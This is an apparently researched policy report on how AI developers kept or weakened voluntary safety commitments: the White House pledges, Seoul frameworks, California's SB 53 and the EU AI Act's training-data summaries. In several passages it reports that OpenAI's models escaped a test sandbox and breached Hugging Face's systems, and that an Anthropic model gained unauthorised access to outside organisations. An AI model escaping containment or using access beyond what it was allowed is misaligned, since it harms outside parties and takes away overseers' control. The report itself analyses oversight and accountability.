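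Secrecy may explain some low scores, particularly those on model weights, but it is a poor explanation for the low score on outside reports of flaws. A company that rewards people for finding flaws has strong reason to advertise the rewards. Eight companies showed no sign of offering them for their AI systems, and most of those companies probably didn't.

Wang and colleagues generously gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it also did something that worked against that step. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. But they rejected Meta's claim that publishing material about its models counted as sharing information on risks.

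Journalists who checked earlier reached similar conclusions. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year and, according to Wang and colleagues, found evidence of work on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still considered the commitments a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than a law.

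### Why early signatories scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September, and electric utilities in the Climate Challenge showed a similar pattern.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| The same group without Inflection AI | 6 | 74.4% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

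The September average also seems to include Palantir's extra points. The paper's individual company scores average about 43 percent, which makes the gap slightly wider.

Two extra months can't explain most of this gap. The July group had about 17 months before the scoring ended, and the September group had about 15. If the July companies had earned their points at a steady rate from the day they signed, they would have scored about 8 points lower with two fewer months, which is a third of the gap. Apple had only five months, so its low score is harder to interpret.

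The type of company explains the scores better than the signing date does. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and none of the later signatories did. Inflection, the exception, scored 36.7 percent, the same as Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI, which all signed in September. However, Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

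Companies earned points for being Forum members, since Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a place where companies share information on risks. But this affected only two of the 30 questions, together worth about 7 points, and members outscored other companies by more than 30 points.

Several September signatories were also a poor fit for the commitments because they developed few models of their own. But this doesn't explain every low score. Cohere and Stability AI developed their own models and scored 43 and 37 percent. Large frontier developers may have had more staff to carry out the commitments and document the results, and they faced more public scrutiny.

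The study can't determine how much the commitments changed any company's conduct. It has no scores from before July 2023 to compare with those from the end of 2024. Because the researchers searched for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, some of the credited work may have started before the companies signed. There is also no comparable group of frontier developers that didn't sign.

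### The Seoul deadline

The next set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments to each publish a safety framework, which is a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They had until the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025.

In the full text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also committed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't stay below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

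Four more companies joined later. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The table shows where companies stood in December 2025, based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

| | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
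| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original 16 companies had a finished framework by the deadline. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, much as websites rewrote their privacy policies in the last month before the GDPR took effect. xAI had only a draft and finished it in August.

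None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 companies as having broken the promise, including non-Chinese companies such as IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Some of the eight could argue that they had no frontier models, since the commitments define these as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. That would excuse them from testing for severe risks, but not from publishing a framework, which they had promised by name to do. They could easily have written a short document explaining why they did not yet need thresholds.

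All six Frontier Model Forum members in the White House study also met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, but Inflection never published one. This again suggests that the type of company matters more than when it signed.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to meet at least one part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus. The group considered all the companies' risk thresholds vague, although several of the published frameworks did address serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

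Some frameworks left out things the companies had explicitly promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), as updated in December 2025, found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, but none in those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had thresholds and both kinds of conditions.

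The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is a new field, and that industries with decades of practice set a high standard. But most companies could have scored much higher by copying their competitors. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

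Many frameworks also let companies decide later what they would do. They used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, and often did not specify who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, which other industries have done for decades and which requires no new science.

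These scores measure what the documents commit companies to do, and companies may be more or less careful in practice. But the Seoul companies promised thresholds that could be checked, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold defined only as "severe" risk. Some of the firmest promises have since weakened. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

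### Late and missing safety reports

Companies had also promised to report publicly on the limits and risks of their models, and in 2025 critics accused several of doing so late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

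The companies had some grounds to argue that they had not broken a promise. Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The Seoul text commits companies to report on their frontier models but sets no deadline for doing so after a release. But a report that arrives weeks later is of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model in the meantime. Frameworks had a fixed deadline, so it was easy to see who had missed it. A similar rule for safety reports would have prevented much of this argument.

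### California makes frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It applies only to companies that train models above a certain amount of computing power and, according to Fortune (2026), have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The law states that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI compliance rules).

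The law does not appear to have led more companies to publish frameworks. METR counted 12 developers with frameworks in December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published in September 2026, still counted 12. This is unsurprising because the law mostly covers companies that already had a framework. In late 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the law's computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), though other major developers were expected to cross it soon. Smaller companies that ignored the Seoul deadline could continue to do so.

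CSIS found that the more ambitious state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 fits this pattern. Legislators modeled it on companies' voluntary frameworks, which made it cheaper for those companies to comply.

The clearest change is in how companies handle the documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to list and justify any significant change within 30 days, in nearly the same words as the law's requirement to justify changes. Zhu found that the framework listed four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the first three from its website, so readers could not check the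 list against them.

Large developers must send California's emergency services office a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)). If these assessments have made companies more careful, outsiders would have trouble telling.

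### Enforcing a company's own promise

A company that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). For the smallest company the law covers, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $15 million for the same company.

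The first public accusation came within weeks. In February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high", the first time it had given any model that rating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

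OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

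A few months earlier, the same accusation would have damaged OpenAI's reputation at most. The threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to make them vaguer or less demanding, as with early website privacy policies. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little, since companies choose their own safety plans and can change them as needed.

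Checking compliance is also difficult. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report that outsiders could compare with it.

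In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but according to KQED, this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like this one. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them.

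OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by extending it to models still in training (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may want both broader coverage and a competitive advantage. A company that has already disclosed an embarrassing failure also has good reason to want its competitors to disclose theirs.

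### Canada's code and the law that never came

In September 2023, the Canadian government launched a voluntary code of conduct for developers and managers of generative AI, covering matters such as accountability. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called it a "critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government had introduced as part of Bill C-27 in June 2022 but which never became law. An official told a parliamentary committee that the code was not regulation and never would be, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

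The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in early 2025, before that year's election. A new government would have to introduce another bill (MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*).

Organisations kept signing the code after the bill died. The code had more than 30 signatories according to an earlier government note, *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In March 2025, six more joined, including the bank CIBC, the chipmaker Intel and a payments company, bringing the total to 46 (Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025)).

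The threat of this law can't have persuaded those six to sign. They may have expected another bill or wanted to reassure customers, and joining required little change if they already followed most of the code. The government published a guide that same month to help managers apply the code, but we can't tell from the number of signatories whether any of them changed how they used AI. Without the law, there was also no set date for a regulator to start checking.

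## What did AI developers do in the year before the EU could fine them?

From 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each new general-purpose model. OpenAI, Google and xAI published none for at least seven months, then released their first summaries between March and early August 2026, as the enforcement date approached. Researchers still counted 46 models without a summary in December. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice did no better at meeting this requirement than Meta, which refused to sign. Outsiders know much less about what developers did to make their models safer, because developers gave most of that information to the AI Office privately.

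### Which models the rules covered

The duties applied immediately to models that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawmakers later postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems but did not change these dates.

An exemption for older products can cause a rush to beat the deadline, as it seems to have done among American trucking companies before the 2007 emission standards. There is little sign of such a rush among AI developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and either company could have gained two more years to comply by launching a week earlier. They may have been unable to finish sooner, or they may have expected the duties to be a very small burden in the first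 year.

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might also try to extend the exemption to a new version, such as a "4.5", by presenting it as an update to an exempt model. Open Future is a European think tank that favours more disclosure.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

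### The code of practice and who signed it

Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began. Its transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and its copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models and describes how to manage their risks.

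Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI made it easier to satisfy the regulator. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement, because officials would mainly check whether they were following the code. The Commission's *General FAQ* added that if a signatory did not carry out every measure straight away, the AI Office would assume it was acting in good faith and would not necessarily treat it as having broken the code.

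A signatory therefore risked little in the first year, while a company that refused could expect more questions from the AI Office. Unsurprisingly, most large Western developers signed. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the 26 initial signatories. Google signed despite concerns about how the EU's rules would affect innovation.

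Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). If Kaplan was right, Meta had a sensible reason to show its compliance another way.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code very harmful to innovation and its copyright rules an "over-reach". It must show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

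Not counting xAI, the list of signatories has since shrunk from 28 names in an earlier copy to 21 in the current one, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight small organisations no longer appear and one has been added. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, so the code may never have been relevant to them. No large developer left as the enforcement date approached, whereas X had left the EU's disinformation code a few months before related duties began. But staying in the AI code was easier than leaving, because a company that left would have faced the same legal duties and more questions. No major Chinese developer has signed.

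### When the training-data summaries appeared

The training-data summary is the best available measure of what developers did during the year, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. In its template, the AI Office asks developers to name the large public datasets they used, the crawlers that collected web pages for them, and the websites that supplied the most material. It also asks about licensed data, users' data and synthetic data (text or images generated by other AI models). The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

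By December 2025 OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major new models in the EU, and all three had signed the code. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that each had published only a short description of its training data. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that GPT-5 was trained on public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. A newspaper could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used its articles.

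Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz searched for summaries that followed the template and had found five by 12 January 2026. Most came from open-source projects, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and one covered Microsoft's Phi. On 4 March 2026, their paper *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers still had not published any such summaries.

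The researchers now run a public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, with the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The August figures come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from the tracker.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to need one but had none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | – |
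| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The number of summaries doubled after enforcement began, but the number of missing ones more than doubled. On both dates, about two thirds of the models on the tracker's lists had a summary. The researchers found some summaries only by accident, on web pages far from the rest of a model's documentation, so a few may have been online before anyone counted them.

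The few available dates for individual summaries fit the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, is dated 23 April. The first known version of the model's training-data summary is dated 26 June, nine weeks later, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a detailed assessment of that summary. OpenAI updated the summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), on 29 July, four days before the enforcement date, but still labelled it version 1.

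OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.5, so that date is at least three months after GPT-5.2's release. OpenAI may have published an earlier version, since it did not change the version number when it updated the other summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September, a month after enforcement began.

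Anthropic was quicker with Claude Opus 5, one of its newest models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model is dated 23 July, the day it released the model and ten days before the enforcement date. But the AI Accountability Lab found no summary for Claude Opus 4.1, to which the duty had applied since August 2025 (*Claude Opus 4.1*).

The AI Act probably caused these companies to publish more than they otherwise would have. Blankvoort and colleagues note that developers had become more secretive about training data as competition grew, so an existing trend towards disclosure can't explain the summaries. This is stronger evidence of additionality than researchers have for most of the environmental programmes. But large developers responded far more to approaching enforcement than to the duty itself, much as websites rewrote their privacy policies just before the GDPR deadline.

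Small teams of researchers had prepared summaries by January, so the task does not seem to take a year. Open Future suggested that the large companies were waiting for somebody else to publish the first complete summary. This could explain the delay in 2025, but it is less convincing after January, when they could have copied the format of the Apertus summary. A more likely reason is that each month without a summary kept information from copyright holders that they could use against the companies.

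### Grades for signatories and non-signatories

The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) defines transparency as information being clear, accurate and consistent, and usefulness as people being able to understand it and act on it. A summary can therefore follow the template fairly well and still be of little use to a photographer who wants to know whether a company used their pictures.

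The table shows the tracker's results for some large developers in early December 2026. The lab had not yet graded 16 of the 80 summaries.

| Developer | Code of practice | Summaries found | Most common grades (transparency, usefulness) | Models listed as lacking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed | 20 | C+, C | 1 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | C, D+ | 6 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 7 | C+, D+ | 4 |
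| Mistral | Signed | 5 | C, C | 2 |
| Google | Signed | 2 | C+, C | 14 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | C+ or C, C | 0 |
| Meta | Refused | 3 | C, D+ | 0 |
| ByteDance | Not signed | 4 | C, D+ | 0 |

All three of Meta's summaries received the same grades as seven of Anthropic's eight graded summaries. OpenAI and Google did slightly better on transparency. On this duty, at least, whether a company signed is a poor predictor of how much it will disclose, perhaps because the law required the same summary from every company.

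All 46 models on the list of missing summaries come from signatories, but the list is clearly too incomplete to show that signatories behaved worse. It covers only 13 companies and leaves out Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot, even though the tracker had found no summaries for them either. GPT-5 is on neither list. The researchers may have looked hardest at companies that had promised to comply.

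The figures for individual companies also need careful interpretation. Google publishes one summary for a whole family of models, so it may think that some of its 14 missing models are already covered. Several of the others are specialised models for robots, which Google could argue are not general-purpose. Many of Microsoft's 20 summaries are for models such as Phi-1, from 2023, that did not need one until August 2027. Microsoft published these summaries early, but old research models are among the least sensitive it could have chosen. Its summary for Phi-4 has the worst grades on the tracker, a D and an F.

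The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the Act and are not legal findings. The lab marked down the GPT-5.5 summary mainly for giving general information where the template encourages more detail. Gahntz leads AI policy at the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for openness and supported the research. But the lab publishes its scores and explains most of its deductions, so developers can dispute them point by point.

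Anthropic and OpenAI both held back details about their data. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's summary scored 56 percent for transparency and 49 percent for usefulness. It named no dataset except Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and did not list the models that had produced its synthetic data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 scored 68 and 48 percent. It also named only Common Crawl but gave much more information about synthetic data.

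In August the lab found that no provider had identified the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most did not specify which edition of Common Crawl they had used, and new editions appear regularly. Some used phrases such as "may use" to describe the removal of illegal content, so readers could not tell whether they had done it. AI safety frameworks contain similar wording about steps such as pausing development.

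Some summaries received much better grades. Pleias, a French developer that has signed the code, has two summaries graded A or A+, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which has not signed, received an A and an A+ for the original Apertus. These examples show that the template is workable, but a company that publishers are suing has more to lose by listing what it copied.

### Trade secrets and unclear scope

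One of developers' two main objections to publishing more is that a detailed summary would help their competitors. The European Commission says its template requires less detail about some sources than others to protect trade secrets. For example, developers can give broad ranges for the size of their datasets.

Open Future doubts that a full summary would reveal important secrets. It argues that the leading developers all train their models on roughly the same data, everything they can collect from the public internet, and would rather not say so. This is plausible for web pages but less so for synthetic data and licensed collections, where companies may well have found methods their competitors would like to copy. It would be hard to justify leaving out the names of large websites to protect secrets.

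The other objection is that it is unclear which models need their own summary. In January 2026 the Commission was still deciding how the rules applied to some newer models, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers all later releases in what the company calls the model's lifecycle. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that Sol may not need a separate summary if it is based on Luna, but thinks models this powerful should each have their own.

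Anthropic's six missing summaries may have a similar explanation. All are for versions between Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, which the company might regard as updates to an exempt model. That would be the loophole Open Future warned about in 2025. But Anthropic has published summaries for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it can't consider every 4.x version exempt.

Unclear scope reasonably excuses some gaps, but not the lack of summaries in the first seven months. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were clearly new models, yet their developers had not published a proper summary for either.

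### What is known about safety

The safety chapter matters more than the summaries for preventing disasters, but there is much less public evidence on whether companies followed it. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during the year. The European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it, but it has not published scores or said which companies are behind.

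Public safety reports can't fill this gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, describes tests of whether users could trick the model into giving harmful answers. But OpenAI was publishing such reports long before the Act applied, so the card doesn't show that the code changed anything. It does show that the company could publish a long technical document promptly when it wanted to.

The clearest evidence comes from two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. California's law required no report, so the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents seems to have had some effect. But the breach was already public, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying quiet.

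In the other case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to a Euronews article cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Both companies had signed the safety chapter a year earlier, and both failed to contain their own models. This doesn't prove that they neglected the code, since careful companies can also have accidents, and developers that disclose their failures look worse than those that hide them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), members of the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, told the Commission that leading developers had inadequate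 security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

There is even less evidence on outside evaluation. In its first formal questions, the AI Office asked developers how much access they gave to external testers and what they did with the testers' advice. Officials probably asked because a year of informal talks had not given them a full answer from every company, though they may have wanted to confirm what they had already heard.

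### The AI Office's first requests

During the window, the AI Office relied on persuasion. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes its approach as very cooperative. This is a first-hand account from the industry's side, as Mätzler, who wrote it, founded a firm that represents AI providers in the EU. The office said it would continue its dialogues with providers after 2 August 2026 and use its new powers where those dialogues were not enough.

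The office had few people for the task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

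The Commission was also under pressure from both sides. Before the enforcement date, research and campaign groups wrote urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. President Trump had threatened the EU with retaliation over a fine against Google under a different law. A developer could reasonably have doubted that the Commission would act quickly against an American company.

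The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Some went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some of these providers received no request because the office had already been in close contact with them.

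More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. Some companies had therefore left questions unanswered during the year when the Commission could not fine them. A company that fails to answer now can receive a second request and then a fine.

The Commission's language sharpened in September. At a press briefing on the 11th, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that he also mentioned the possibility of recalling a model, the strongest measure in the Act. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific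 Panel*.

The extent of the AI Office's power over the two escapes is unclear, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing. A Commission official replied that the office would not police tests themselves, but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. If Scannell is right, the AI Office has no power over testing, the stage at which the year's most alarming incidents occurred.

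The AI Office has also made it easier to report violations. Businesses that build products on another company's model can now complain about the model's developer, including over a missing summary. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that these businesses must give their names and that the developer can see the file. A small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. Employees and others who work with a developer can report it anonymously.

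By early December the AI Office had announced no fines against providers of general-purpose models, but its questions may have prompted some companies outside the code to publish summaries. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Four months later, its tracker also listed summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but still none from Alibaba, Baidu or Moonshot. The Commission has not said which companies it contacted, so the timing could be a coincidence.

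## Do AI developers rewrite their promises, or the rules, while they wait?

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that let them do less if their rivals do less. Anthropic has replaced a firm promise to pause training with one that applies only in certain competitive situations, and Google has removed a sentence about putting development on hold. Meanwhile, companies have tried to influence which rules will bind them by asking lawmakers to postpone some, suing to block one and drafting others themselves.

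### Clauses about rivals

Google published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) six days before the Seoul deadline. In it, the company warned that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether" other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind (2025) called this a collective-action problem, because one company's defences against theft achieve much less if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere.

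In April, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

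A footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since it would be adding only a little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The table shows how these clauses changed, alongside what each company said about pausing.

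| Framework | If rivals have weaker safeguards | Pausing or delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | May not adopt its own recommendations | May put deployment or development on hold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its requirements, on four conditions | Sets conditions for halting development |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its required safeguards | Will pause training until security is adequate |
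| Google, September 2025 | Counts its own release as adding less risk | Will not release a dangerous model without internal approval |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone | Will delay in two competitive situations |
| Google, April 2026 | Same as September 2025 | Same as September 2025 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Same as February 2026 | Same, but "would strongly consider pausing" in others |

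### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that crossed a danger threshold needed a higher standard of security. If Anthropic could not meet that standard at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would delete the model's weights. Anthropic also wrote that "we will pause training" of equally capable models until the security standard was in place.

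Anthropic made this standard easier to meet just before having to apply it. Version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders and state-controlled employees from the threats the standard covers. Anthropic argued that the main danger from these models came from many users getting around their safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the weights. That may be right, but the company started applying the standard to its models that same month.

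On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would argue for the more ambitious industry-wide measures, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in only two situations:

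- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

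Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely situation. It acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Under its clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival's weaker safeguards have changed the risks before it relaxes its own, so its safeguards should stay in place if it can't tell. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if it can't tell what its rivals are doing.

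The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded its risk thresholds. That promise included no exception for when rivals were careless.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

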